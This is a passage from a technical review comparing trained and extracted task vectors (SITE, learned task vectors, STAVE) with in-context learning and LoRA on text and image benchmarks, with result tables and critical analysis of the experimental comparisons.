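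| Method | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 9.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| Task vector | 59.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| I2CL | 79.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 46.4 |
| ICL, ten demonstrations | 76.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| SITE | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| LoRA | 86.8 | 45.8 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 58.5 |

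SITE beats ICL on all four benchmarks, but it can learn from the whole training set for each task, whereas ICL has only ten demonstrations. LoRA is a fairer comparison, and SITE matches it on average. I2CL beats ICL on the short tasks and on Big-Bench Hard, but does much worse than ICL on the other two benchmarks.

When Park and colleagues took the head outputs from a single prompt instead of averaging them over 50, SITE's average score fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%. Most of its advantage must come from choosing where to inject the outputs and how strongly. In Woo and colleagues' tests, SITE beat I2CL on all three models, by 2.4 to 4.5 points, but trailed ICL on Llama and Gemma.

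Learned weights can only rescale what the heads already produce. In GPT-J, each of Saglam and colleagues' vectors combines 16 average head outputs, although the activation it changes has 4,096 numbers. LoRA outperformed SITE on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, which led Park and colleagues to suspect that activations taken from demonstrations hold too little information for the hardest tasks.

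## Learned task vectors: training the vector on correct answers

At ICLR 2026, Yang and colleagues presented learned task vectors, which they train directly on labelled answers. I2CL and SITE, by contrast, learn only how strongly to use activations taken from demonstrations.

### The loss

In the simplest case, a single vector is added to the last token's activation at one layer. More generally, a researcher chooses a set of layers $\mathbb{L}$ and a set of token positions $\mathbb{P}$, and trains a separate vector for each combination of the two:

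$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \theta_{\ell,t} \qquad \text{for } \ell \in \mathbb{L},\; t \in \mathbb{P}$$

With $\theta$ standing for all these vectors together, the loss is again the negative log probability of the correct answer:

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta, \mathbb{L}, \mathbb{P})$$

If the prompt is "Corn →" and the model gives "Yellow" a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. For answers of several tokens, training uses the average log probability per token.

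An extracted vector is flawed if the model inferred the task incorrectly from its demonstrations, or represented it in a form that later layers can use only while the demonstrations are present. The loss above doesn't depend on demonstrations, so training may find a vector that no prompt would produce.

### How many labelled examples the training uses

For each task, Yang and colleagues took as many labelled examples from the training data as there were in the test set and split them into training and validation sets. The antonym task has 400 test words, so the researchers used 400 other words, 240 for training and 160 for validation. The classification tasks have test sets of up to 1,000 items, so they used up to 1,000 labelled examples each. The smallest task, naming capitals, used 97.

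Training ran for at most ten rounds of 100 randomly chosen examples. It stopped early if validation accuracy did not improve for two rounds, and the researchers kept the vector with the best validation accuracy. The ICL prompts used for comparison contained eight demonstrations, chosen at random for each query.

### Seven tasks and five changes

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B on seven tasks. In three of them, the model names a country's capital, gives a word's first letter in upper case, or gives an antonym. The other four are classification tasks: SST-2 and TREC, on which the Rutgers group had tested I2CL, and SNLI and RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

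Yang and colleagues first injected a single vector at the last token, testing each layer separately. Averaged over the seven tasks, the learned vector beat the task vector and the function vector at every layer, and in the early layers it matched or exceeded ICL. Its accuracy declined with depth but stayed well above that of the extracted vectors, which became nearly useless in late layers. Earlier researchers had suspected that a model can't use a vector injected beyond a certain depth, but these results suggest that the limit is specific to extracted vectors.

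They then fixed the injection at layer 16, the middle of the model, and changed the position, the layers or the prompt. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Where the vectors enter | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.80 | 37.30 | 83.49 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.16 | 2.68 | 78.39 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 17.97 | 31.88 | 86.43 |
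| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18 | 6.05 | 82.44 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.15 | 0.38 | 51.39 |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations | 56.12 | 74.78 | 84.61 |

ICL alone scored slightly under 80%. Layer 16 may be a poor choice for the extracted vectors, whose inventors selected the layer more carefully. However, testing every layer showed that a better choice would not have closed the gap.

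The result for the fourth token is the most surprising. In a long film review, many tokens follow the fourth, and the answer depends on the last token's activation, so attention heads in the upper half of the model must have carried the vector's effect forward. Training could find a vector whose effect carries forward in this way, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this of an activation extracted at the fourth token of a prompt.

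Adding more vectors did not always help. Average accuracy dropped to 51.39% with vectors at five tokens and every fourth layer. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to the three word tasks, which they think are so simple that many vectors overfit them. The average would be about the same if accuracy were 90% on the four classification tasks and zero on the word tasks. Another possible cause is that the last five tokens can include the query word itself, since the prompt in a word task consists of one word and "Answer:". Changing that word's activations from the first layer onwards may stop the model from reading it.

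The accuracy with a vector at every fourth layer is uncertain. An appendix gives it as 86.43%, but the main table lists the same number for five tokens at layer 16, so one of the two is probably a copying error. With a vector at every eighth layer, accuracy was 88.50%.

For the last row, Yang and colleagues trained the vector with demonstrations in the prompt and kept them there for the test. The trained vector added about five points to ICL, while both extracted vectors made it worse. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a similar combination, fine-tuning a model directly on few-shot prompts.

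### Larger models

The results on larger models are less favourable to a single learned vector. These averages also come from injection at the middle layer:

| Model | No demonstrations | ICL | Learned vector | Learned vector with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.51 | 81.93 | 78.18 | 88.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.52 | 85.44 | 75.59 | 87.08 |
| Yi-34B | 14.82 | 81.33 | 81.37 | 89.69 |

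The learned vector reached the level of ICL on Yi-34B but was almost ten points behind on Qwen2.5-32B, although Yang and colleagues say it reached that level on both models. It also depended more on position in Qwen2.5-32B, scoring only 36.04% at the fourth token. Vectors at the last five tokens raised that model's score to 87.24%, slightly above ICL, so some models may need more than one vector. The researchers ran all models above ten billion parameters compressed to 4 bits, which may have affected the results in every column.

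### Against other ways of training a few numbers

The vector is trained on labels, so other small training methods are a natural comparison. Yang and colleagues tested two on SST-2, both restricted to the first layer. LoRA trained a minimal addition to one weight matrix, using 8,192 numbers. Prefix tuning trained extra keys and values for the attention heads, using 4,096 numbers, the same as the learned vector. The learned vector scored 92.89%, LoRA 91.63% and prefix tuning 85.67%.

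The lead over LoRA is too small to be strong evidence that the learned vector is better. It is at most 13 sentences in a test set of up to 1,000, on a single task, and the published comparison includes no repeated runs. LoRA users also normally train far more parameters, across many layers. The result does show that a single vector can compete with LoRA when only a few thousand parameters are trained.

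Yang and colleagues also compared the learned vector with I2CL, which they applied at one layer at a time in Llama-2-7B, again on SST-2. The learned vector was more accurate at every layer. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with state vectors, since I2CL normally acts on all layers and loses a good deal of accuracy when restricted to some of them.

### Short-sighted choices

All the tasks so far have short answers that are either right or wrong. To test longer output, Yang and colleagues used questions that offer a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, such as a donut now or two donuts in an hour. They trained the vector to make the model choose the immediate reward. ChatGPT-5 then rated the answers to 450 new questions, with 10 for the short-sighted choice and 0 for the far-sighted choice or an irrelevant reply.

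The learned vector received higher average ratings than ICL and both extracted vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results on the other models. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that learned vectors work for complex generation, but the task is fairly easy. The question already contains both options, so the model needs only a consistent preference and can copy the wording. The test doesn't show whether a learned vector can guide a long text, or how fluent that text would be.

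### What the vector has learned about the task

Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each of the seven tasks and measured the cosine similarity between each pair of the 35 vectors. Vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions, and vectors for different tasks mostly did not. The exception was SNLI and RTE, whose vectors were moderately similar. Both tasks use the answers "true" and "false", and SNLI also uses "maybe".

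Yang and colleagues then injected the SNLI vector on the other tasks. It scored 46.21% on RTE and at most 1.30% on any other task. The vector for capitals, whose answers appear in no other task, scored 9.39% on RTE and less on the rest. They conclude that a vector transfers only between tasks whose possible answers overlap.

RTE has two possible answers, so the transferred vector's 46.21% accuracy is no better than random guessing. The model may sometimes have answered "maybe", which would count as wrong. Either way, the vector made the model answer in roughly the right vocabulary, but there is no evidence that it helped the model judge whether one sentence follows from another.

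Vectors can also be added together. Yang and colleagues trained one vector for translating English into French and another for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. With the sum of the two, the model turned words such as "actor" into their feminine French forms ("actrice") more accurately than with demonstrations or with no help. This, too, might depend mostly on the answers, since one vector makes French words more likely and the other feminine ones.

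### How attention heads pass the vector on

To explain how an injected vector changes the answer, Yang and colleagues looked first at the attention heads above the injection layer. After the value matrix $W_V$, each head applies an output matrix $W_O$, which converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. If the last token's activation changes from $h$ to $h + \theta$, the head's output at that token gains the term

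$$c\, W_O W_V\, \theta$$

where $c$ is the weight that the last token gives to itself. This formula ignores the rescaling that the model applies to activations before each attention layer. The vector might also work by changing the weights themselves, since the last token's query and key depend on the altered activation. Yang and colleagues argue that the value and output matrices matter most.

The first test computed $W_O W_V \theta$ for every head above the injection layer, added up the results and rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$. Injecting this vector in place of $\theta$ recovered much of the accuracy gain on Llama-3.1-8B and also worked on four other models. It failed on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-70B.

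This test is rather indirect even when it succeeds. In a normal run, a head in layer 25 adds its output at layer 25. Here that output enters at layer 16, so the layers in between also process it. Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's share at its own layer, which is closer to a normal run, and got lower accuracy. They attribute this to the different sizes of activations across layers. The successful test therefore shows that the sum of the head terms is also a good task vector, but not that the original vector works through those heads.

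A similar reconstruction from the MLPs recovered much less, and adding it to the heads' sum gave no improvement. These results may understate what the MLPs contribute, because an MLP is non-linear and the researchers ran each one on $\theta$ alone, without the activation that would normally accompany it.

In the second test, Yang and colleagues scored each head and removed the highest-scoring ones. The score is the size of the head's output $a$ multiplied by the size of the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to $a$. A high score means that changing the head's output would have a large effect on the answer. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring 10% of heads above the injection layer to zero, which is about 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. In all eight models, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of heads at random.

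So a small share of the heads matters a great deal, but the score doesn't distinguish heads that pass on the vector from heads that the model needs for the task anyway. Their location helps somewhat. In every model, most of the important heads were in the layers just after the injection, and they attended more than random heads did to the last few tokens, where the vector is. Random heads attended mostly to the first token. In five of the eight models, a second group of important heads appeared near the final layers.

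The strongest evidence for the role of the value and output matrices comes from a different kind of vector, one that changes whether a model refuses a request. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores while steering with these vectors, so that the vectors could not alter which tokens the heads attend to. Performance dropped by only 8.83% across three model families. This tests the matrices' role directly, although task vectors could differ from refusal vectors.

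### Rotation in early layers, scaling in late ones

A vector injected at layer 8 and one injected at layer 24 can both produce the right answer, but they correspond to very different tokens. Yang and colleagues converted each vector into token probabilities, as Hendel and colleagues had done with task vectors. On SST-2, the early vector for Llama-3-8B gave fragments such as "tring" and "erk", while the late one gave "positive" and "negative" in several spellings. The activations aligned with the label words immediately after a late injection, but took several layers to do so after an early one.

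In Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern changed from one to the other between layers 18 and 20. When the prompt contains demonstrations, the model's activations begin to align with the label words at about the same depth. The decoded words were less clear in other model families, and in Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B even the vectors from late layers gave mostly unrelated tokens.

Yang and colleagues propose that the layers above the injection act on the vector almost like a single matrix $W$, so that the final activation changes by about $W\theta$. Any matrix can be split into two parts:

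$$W = Q\Sigma$$

Here $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions, and $Q$ rotates the result without changing its length. Suppose each activation had two numbers, and a larger second number made the label words more likely. An early vector $(3, 0)$ would need a quarter turn to become $(0, 3)$. A late vector $(0, 1)$ already points in that direction, so the remaining layers would only have to make it three times longer.

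To estimate $W$, the researchers perturbed the trained vector with random noise half its length and recorded how the final activations changed. They then applied only the rotation $Q$ to the original vectors. This substantially increased alignment with the label words, especially for early vectors, and some early vectors that had decoded to fragments now decoded to words related to the task. The rotation was also weaker the later the vector was injected. These results are the main evidence for the claim that the model rotates early vectors and mostly scales late ones.

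Some of that trend follows from the transformer architecture. A vector injected late passes through few remaining layers, so there is little opportunity to rotate it, whatever the task.

A further test checks whether $W$ is good enough to design a vector. If $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the directions in the final activation that raise the scores of "positive" and "negative", then the vector that raises both most efficiently is proportional to

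$$W^\top (u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$$

Yang and colleagues computed this vector, rescaled it and injected it. At most layers it was about as accurate as the trained vector. They also proved a bound on the error of such a reconstruction, but the proof requires more noisy vectors than an activation has dimensions (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). The fit used the SST-2 training prompts, at most 1,000 in total, so the bound covers the experiment only if each prompt was used for many noisy vectors.

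The designed vector also indicates what a task vector does on SST-2, because it raises the scores of both labels without containing any information about which one is correct. Suppose the model gives "positive" a score of 2, "negative" a score of 1 and some irrelevant word a score of 5 after a favourable review, and swaps the first two scores after an unfavourable one. Without a vector, the model writes the irrelevant word both times. Adding 6 to the scores of both labels gives 8, 7 and 5 for the first review and 7, 8 and 5 for the second, so the model labels both correctly. The model's scores already distinguished the two reviews, and the vector only made it answer with a label.

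Favouring a fixed set of answers can't fully explain the antonym task, because almost any adjective can be an antonym of another. The vector's effect has to depend on the query word. Yang and colleagues fitted $W$ only on SST-2, so it is unclear how well the linear account holds for tasks like this.

### Does this still replace demonstrations?

The main objection to learned task vectors is that they are a small form of fine-tuning. They are produced without demonstrations, so they can't summarise what the model learned from demonstrations. Other researchers make a similar distinction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) classifies vectors found by optimisation as "fine-tuned" steering vectors, and Kwon and colleagues distinguish task vectors, which they describe as training-free, from few-shot fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend their method as a lightweight alternative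 to LoRA.

Kwon and colleagues also propose a standard that the objection can appeal to. A good task vector, in their view, should reproduce the model's predictions with demonstrations, including its uncertainty. They measure the discrepancy as

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_c P_{\mathrm{icl}}(c \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{icl}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{tv}}(c \mid x)}\right]$$

where $P_{\mathrm{icl}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{tv}}$ are the probabilities of each label $c$ with demonstrations and with the vector. Suppose that the correct label has a probability of 0.8 with demonstrations. A vector that gives it 0.7 has a discrepancy of about 0.03, and one that gives it 0.99 has a discrepancy of about 0.43. The training loss prefers the second vector and this measure prefers the first.

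For extracted vectors, matching ICL and answering accurately largely go together. Kwon and colleagues tested four methods on four classification tasks and found that a lower discrepancy from ICL went with higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. But a learned vector that is more accurate than ICL must sometimes give different answers from it. Yang and colleagues did not measure this discrepancy. They report that learned vectors move the activations towards those seen with demonstrations, and conclude that the vectors capture the essence of ICL. However, they measured the accuracy of the decoded activations, the gap between the right and wrong labels, and alignment with the label words, all of which would tend to improve with any method that makes the model answer correctly.

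The other part of the objection is that the learned vector had more data. On antonyms, it used 400 labelled words, while each ICL prompt had eight. More demonstrations would probably have helped ICL. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured an ICL average of 86.8% with five demonstrations and 90.8% with fifteen on the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, found that two-class tasks needed only 16 to 32 demonstrations, while accuracy on tasks with more classes was still rising at 128. Eight may therefore be too few for TREC, which has six classes.

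The comparison with function vectors is fairer than it first appears, because they also drew on many labelled examples. Yang and colleagues averaged the head outputs over prompts for every test query, each with its own eight demonstrations. For antonyms, that makes 3,200 demonstrations drawn from a training set of 600 words, so the function vector used nearly every labelled example. It still scored far below the learned vector. A shortage of labels can't explain that gap, but it may explain some of the gap between the learned vector and ICL.

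One defence of learned vectors is that extra labels do not guarantee better results than demonstrations. With up to 256 training queries per task, Ding and colleagues got an average of 77.7% from LoRA and 63.9% from prefix tuning, both below ICL with five demonstrations, though two vectors trained at the model's input reached 91.5%. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. Having 50 times as many labels is therefore a smaller advantage than it sounds, because the first few examples help much more in a prompt than in training.

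They can also reply that a fixed vector is too limited to teach the model much, so it must mostly bring out abilities the model already has, as demonstrations do. Results from image models offer some support for this. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors did at least as well as a LoRA of the same size at reproducing the gains from reinforcement learning. But when fine-tuning had taught the model to draw people it had never seen, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain, less than the LoRA did.

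But the same limitation makes it hard to distinguish a vector from a fine-tune. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes LoRA fine-tunes that behave much like adding one constant vector. Used alone, the extracted vector matched the LoRA in early layers, though it generalised less well. If some fine-tunes are nearly equivalent to adding a vector, then a method isn't a kind of in-context learning just because it adds one.

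The objection is right about what a learned vector is, and it weakens any conclusion about how ICL works. High accuracy shows that some vector can make the model do the task, but not that the model forms such a vector when it reads demonstrations, which is what Hendel and colleagues set out to test. The distinction matters much less to a developer who has a few hundred labelled examples and wants shorter prompts, since the vector can still replace the demonstrations at inference.

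Learned vectors' advantage over ICL may not hold for a developer with only eight examples. Yang and colleagues did not train a vector on the same few examples that ICL received, and their procedure needs additional labels for validation. In the closest test, the Rutgers group trained LoRA and IA3 on the same demonstrations that ICL used, and they scored about three points below ICL. Learned vectors might do better than either method, but so far they have had many more labels than ICL in the tests where they beat it.

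## Two trained vectors in place of image-and-text demonstrations

Demonstrations take up much more of a prompt when they contain images. A multimodal model converts each image into a series of vectors, called image tokens, and processes them like the tokens of a sentence. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) lists 256 image tokens per picture for Qwen-VL, which can process 8,192 tokens. Thirty-two pictures would fill its context and leave no room for a question. LLaVA-Interleave-7B (LLaVA for short) uses 729 tokens per picture, so eight demonstrations with one picture each add 5,832 image tokens to the prompt.

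Demonstrations seem to teach multimodal models less than they teach text models, which makes the computing resources they use harder to justify. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that multimodal models often use demonstrations to narrow down the possible answers, for example by copying the answer format, and learn less about how to get from the picture to the answer. When a demonstration's picture resembles the one in the query, the model may copy the demonstration's caption. If demonstrations mostly supply a format, a small vector might be able to supply it too.

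### Earlier vectors for multimodal models

Extraction methods designed for text recover only part of the benefit of image demonstrations. In *LIVE*, Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on IDEFICS-9B with VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. The model scored 29.3% with no demonstrations and 56.2% with 32. The task vector reached 43.7%, an in-context vector 34.8% and the function vector 30.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the variety of the questions. "What is this?" requires recognition, while "How many are there?" requires counting, so one extracted vector has to cover several tasks.

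Huang and colleagues use more examples for their multimodal task vectors (MTV) and insert them in more places in the model. For visual questions, they run the model 100 times with four demonstrations each and average every attention head's output at the last token. They then use another 100 labelled examples to search for the heads whose outputs the averages will replace. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from visually impaired people, MTV raised the accuracy of VILA-1.5-8B from 28.0% to 55.2%, compared with 44.2% for eight demonstrations. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, Qwen-VL scored 62.0% both with MTV and with four demonstrations. The best heads vary between tasks and models, according to *Where and What Matters* (2025), so a new task may need a new search.

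LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL instead train new numbers inside every layer. They all start from the same fact about attention. Let $\mu$ be the share of its attention that a query token gives to the demonstrations. The output of a head at that token is then

$$a = a_{\text{query}} + \mu\,(a_{\text{demos}} - a_{\text{query}})$$

where $a_{\text{query}}$ is what the head would compute from the query's tokens alone, and $a_{\text{demos}}$ what it would compute from the demonstrations alone. The demonstrations shift the output, and both the size and the direction of the shift depend on the query.

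LIVE approximates the shift with one trained vector per layer, added at the same strength for every query. Peng and colleagues train these vectors to reproduce the model's output probabilities when prompted with 32 random demonstrations, and to favour the correct answer. Trained on 8,000 labelled examples, LIVE scored 58.5% on VQAv2, slightly more than the model scored with the 32 demonstrations.

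MimIC, by Jiang and colleagues, follows the formula more closely. It trains a separate vector for each attention head to represent the difference in brackets, and a small function to estimate $\mu$ from the query. The training also aims to make the activations at every layer match those of the model with demonstrations.

*HiFICL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind state vectors) gives each attention head a few trained keys and values in place of those that real demonstrations would produce. The paper trains them only on correct answers, without trying to match the model's behaviour when it is given demonstrations.

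### One vector for the answer position and one for the rest

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues proposed a method that changes nothing inside the layers. STAVE (Structured Task Adaptation via Embeddings) adds two trained vectors to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. Suppose that the prompt is a photograph followed by "What black veggie is on this pizza? Answer:". The model predicts the first token of its answer from the final colon. STAVE adds a readout vector $v_R$ to the colon and to the word "Answer", and a context vector $v_C$ to the image tokens, the question and any instructions:

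$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \frac{v_R}{\sqrt{N_R}} \;\;\text{(readout tokens)}, \qquad e_t \leftarrow e_t + \frac{v_C}{\sqrt{N_C}} \;\;\text{(context tokens)}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of tokens that receive each vector. In LLaVA, where the image alone has 729 tokens, each context token receives about 1/28 of $v_C$. This scaling keeps the total size of the change the same regardless of how many tokens an image has. Without it, the VQAv2 accuracy of Idefics2-8B fell from 73.5% to 67.6%.

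The two vectors contain 8,192 numbers for LLaVA, compared with about 131,000 for LIVE, 2.2 million for HiFICL and 17 million for MimIC. They add no tokens to the prompt, so time to first token and memory use stay at zero-shot levels.

Training leaves the model's weights fixed and uses each labelled example in two prompts. One contains between one and eight demonstrations before the query, and the other contains none. The loss is the sum of the usual answer losses for the two prompts:

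$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{without}}$$

Prompts with demonstrations could in principle pull the vectors in the wrong direction for prompts without them. If $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the gradients of the two losses, a small enough step on their sum lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}}$ whenever

$$\|g_0\|^2 + g_0 \cdot g_1 > 0$$

This holds unless the gradients conflict strongly.

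### Why the vectors enter at the input

A vector added after layer 16 can't affect what layers 1 to 16 have already computed. Those layers keep the prompt's original keys and values, so the answer's tokens still attend to an unchanged prompt there. Only a change to the input embeddings passes through every layer.

A change to the prompt after the last layer can affect only the first token of the answer, which the model predicts from the prompt's last token. The model predicts the rest of the answer from the answer's own tokens, and no attention head remains to carry the change to them.

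Ding and colleagues also prove that, for any sufficiently small change to the prompt's activations at one or more later layers, some change to the input embeddings has practically the same effect on the first answer token. The proof assumes that no layer completely cancels out a small change. It also allows a different vector for every token of every prompt, whereas STAVE uses two vectors for the whole task. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two fixed vectors at the input can match LIVE's fixed vector in each layer.

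When Ding and colleagues moved the two vectors from the input to later layers in Idefics2 and Qwen-VL, no later position scored higher than the input on any of the four combinations of model and dataset. With the vectors placed after the last layer, two of the four scores were below zero-shot. The single learned vectors of Yang and colleagues also became less accurate when inserted at deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

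Prompt tuning also works at the input, but it inserts trained "virtual tokens" into the prompt instead of changing the existing ones. Suppose an attention head puts 60% of its attention on the image and 40% on the question. If an inserted token takes half of the attention, the image is left with 30% and the question with 20%, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. Adding a vector to existing tokens can change this ratio because it changes their keys and queries. Inserted tokens can change it only indirectly, in later layers, by altering the activations those layers receive.

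### Why one shared vector is diluted

Image tokens make up most of the prompt, but each has almost no direct effect on the answer. This is a problem for the simpler approach of adding a single vector to the whole prompt.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss at token $t$, which measures how strongly a small change to that token would affect the loss. If a set $S$ of tokens shares one vector and the total size of the change is $\rho$, the loss can fall by at most about

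$$\Gamma(S) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{|S|}}\,\Big\|\sum_{t\in S} g_t\Big\|$$

Suppose two readout tokens have identical gradients of length 1 and 98 image tokens have zero gradients. A vector on the readout tokens alone gives $2\rho/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41\rho$. A vector on all 100 tokens gives $2\rho/\sqrt{100} = 0.2\rho$, about a seventh as much, because 98% of the change goes to tokens where it has no effect.

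Real models come close to this example. For Idefics2 on a flower-recognition task, Ding and colleagues found that a shared vector would put 61% of the change on image tokens, which had 0.002% of the gradient, and 1.9% on readout tokens, which had 76%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, enlarging the image from 64 to 4,096 tokens reduced the possible effect of a shared vector by 81% but did not reduce that of separate readout and context vectors.

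In Idefics2, the best change for the readout tokens was also almost at right angles to the best change for the context tokens, so one vector could not provide both. For small changes of equal size in LLaVA, separate readout and context vectors lowered the loss 3.4 to 7.5 times as much as one shared vector. Two vectors assigned to random groups of the same sizes did no better than one, so the choice of groups matters more than the number of vectors.

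After training, the advantage on image tasks is much smaller. A shared vector scored 75.7% on VQAv2 in LLaVA, and the two STAVE vectors scored 76.1%. The formula compares small changes of equal size, but training can enlarge a diluted vector until it works. On text tasks, two vectors beat a shared one by 27 to 44 points on average, depending on how far apart the two best directions were. Text prompts have no image tokens, so image dilution can't explain that gap. Ding and colleagues attribute it to the difference in direction.

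### Results on questions and captions

The main tests follow the procedure in the MimIC and HiFICL papers. Training uses 1,000 labelled examples, and the demonstrations come from the same set. VQAv2 and OK-VQA scores are percentage accuracies. COCO captions are scored with CIDEr, which rewards captions that share distinctive wording with human ones.

| Method | LLaVA VQAv2 | LLaVA OK-VQA | LLaVA COCO | Idefics2 VQAv2 | Idefics2 OK-VQA | Idefics2 COCO |
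|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 27.7 | 12.9 | 107.3 | 47.6 | 29.5 | 80.5 |
| 8 demonstrations | 68.6 | 48.4 | 118.9 | 67.4 | 57.4 | 119.3 |
| 32 demonstrations | 62.6 | 39.4 | 124.6 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 122.4 |
| LoRA | 74.7 | 53.1 | 129.4 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 132.8 |
| Prompt tuning, best position | 74.7 | 54.2 | 129.7 | 72.8 | 59.2 | 131.2 |
| LIVE | 75.2 | 53.7 | 129.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 128.2 |
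| MimIC | 75.2 | 55.7 | 128.1 | 71.3 | 59.7 | 132.4 |
| HiFICL | 75.4 | 54.5 | 130.2 | 71.6 | 60.3 | 128.7 |
| STAVE | 76.1 | 55.8 | 130.5 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 134.2 |

STAVE has the highest score in every column, and on VQAv2 in LLaVA it beats eight demonstrations by 7.5 points. Using 32 demonstrations lowers accuracy on both sets of questions. Ding and colleagues scored the 32-demonstration prompts on only 1,000 questions, versus 10,000 VQAv2 questions for the other rows. But a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, too small to explain a drop from 68.6% to 62.6%. Accuracy also fell in Li and colleagues' HiFICL tests of Idefics2, from 66.2% with eight demonstrations to 50.6% with 32.

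The margins over other trained methods are much narrower. STAVE leads prompt tuning by 1.3 points on VQAv2 in LLaVA and by 0.7 in Idefics2. On LLaVA captions the lead is 0.8, less than the standard deviation across STAVE's three runs (1.2). Its lead over MimIC on OK-VQA in LLaVA is less than 0.1. Prompt tuning used 20 virtual tokens, which contain ten times as many numbers as STAVE uses, so STAVE is more compact even where its accuracy is about the same.

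Ding and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and their paper is a preprint. The HiFICL paper allows a partial check because it reports several of the same tests. Its VQAv2 scores for LLaVA are 74.2% for LIVE, 74.4% for MimIC and 74.7% for HiFICL, all slightly lower than in the table above, so Ding and colleagues do not seem to have put the competing methods at a disadvantage on that test. On LLaVA captions, however, Li and colleagues report 131.7 for MimIC and 133.2 for HiFICL, both higher than STAVE's 130.5. This makes STAVE's lead on that task doubtful, although the two set-ups can't have been identical, since LLaVA's captioning score without demonstrations is 115.2 in one paper and 107.3 in the other.

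The scores are also somewhat optimistic because, as in the earlier papers, each comes from the training epoch that scored best on the evaluation data itself. Ding and colleagues show that STAVE stayed ahead from the fourth epoch onwards on the four combinations they checked, so its lead there does not depend on one lucky epoch. However, on OK-VQA in Idefics2, STAVE beat the strongest competitor only at learning rates between 0.0007 and 0.002.

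Further tests avoid this problem by choosing checkpoints on separate validation examples. With three newer models, STAVE had the best average on five of six combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was 0.4 points or less on three of the five and between 1.5 and 2 points on the other two, both with Idefics3-8B. On the sixth, VizWiz with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it trailed MimIC by 2.1 points. HiFICL did better than STAVE on four of six tests that required distinguishing textures, flowers or birds that had not appeared as training queries. Ding and colleagues suggest that such tasks require new visual evidence in each layer, which HiFICL can add but STAVE's two input vectors can't.

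### Results on 18 text tasks

STAVE also works without images, because the readout and context groups exist in any prompt. Ding and colleagues tested it on the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues with Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, GPT-J and LLaMA 7B. The researchers used a separate development set to choose settings. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 12.5 |
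| Function vector | 48.2 |
| Task vector | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 77.7 |
| Prompt tuning, best position | 83.9 |
| 5 demonstrations | 86.8 |
| 15 demonstrations | 90.8 |
| SITE | 91.0 |
| STAVE | 91.5 |

The task vector retains 87% of the accuracy of five demonstrations, which agrees with the 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues reported. SITE, which uses trained weights to mix average head outputs into the model, is half a point behind STAVE but slightly ahead on LLaMA 7B. Both methods are about as accurate as 15 demonstrations. The average weights each task by its number of test queries, so the tasks with single letters, which have 12 or 13 queries, hardly affect it.

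LoRA's low score may partly reflect limited tuning. Park and colleagues found it only three points behind SITE on 57 short tasks, whereas here it is 13 points behind. Ding and colleagues tried two learning rates for LoRA and trained it for at most 500 steps. The learning rates chosen for STAVE ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, and some of its runs took 1,000 steps.

One objection to learned task vectors is that they are a small form of fine-tuning and use more labelled data than ICL does. This applies equally to STAVE. However, when trained on the image tasks with 100 examples instead of 1,000, STAVE lost only a few points, while MimIC and HiFICL lost far more on Idefics2.

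### Putting demonstrations back into the prompt

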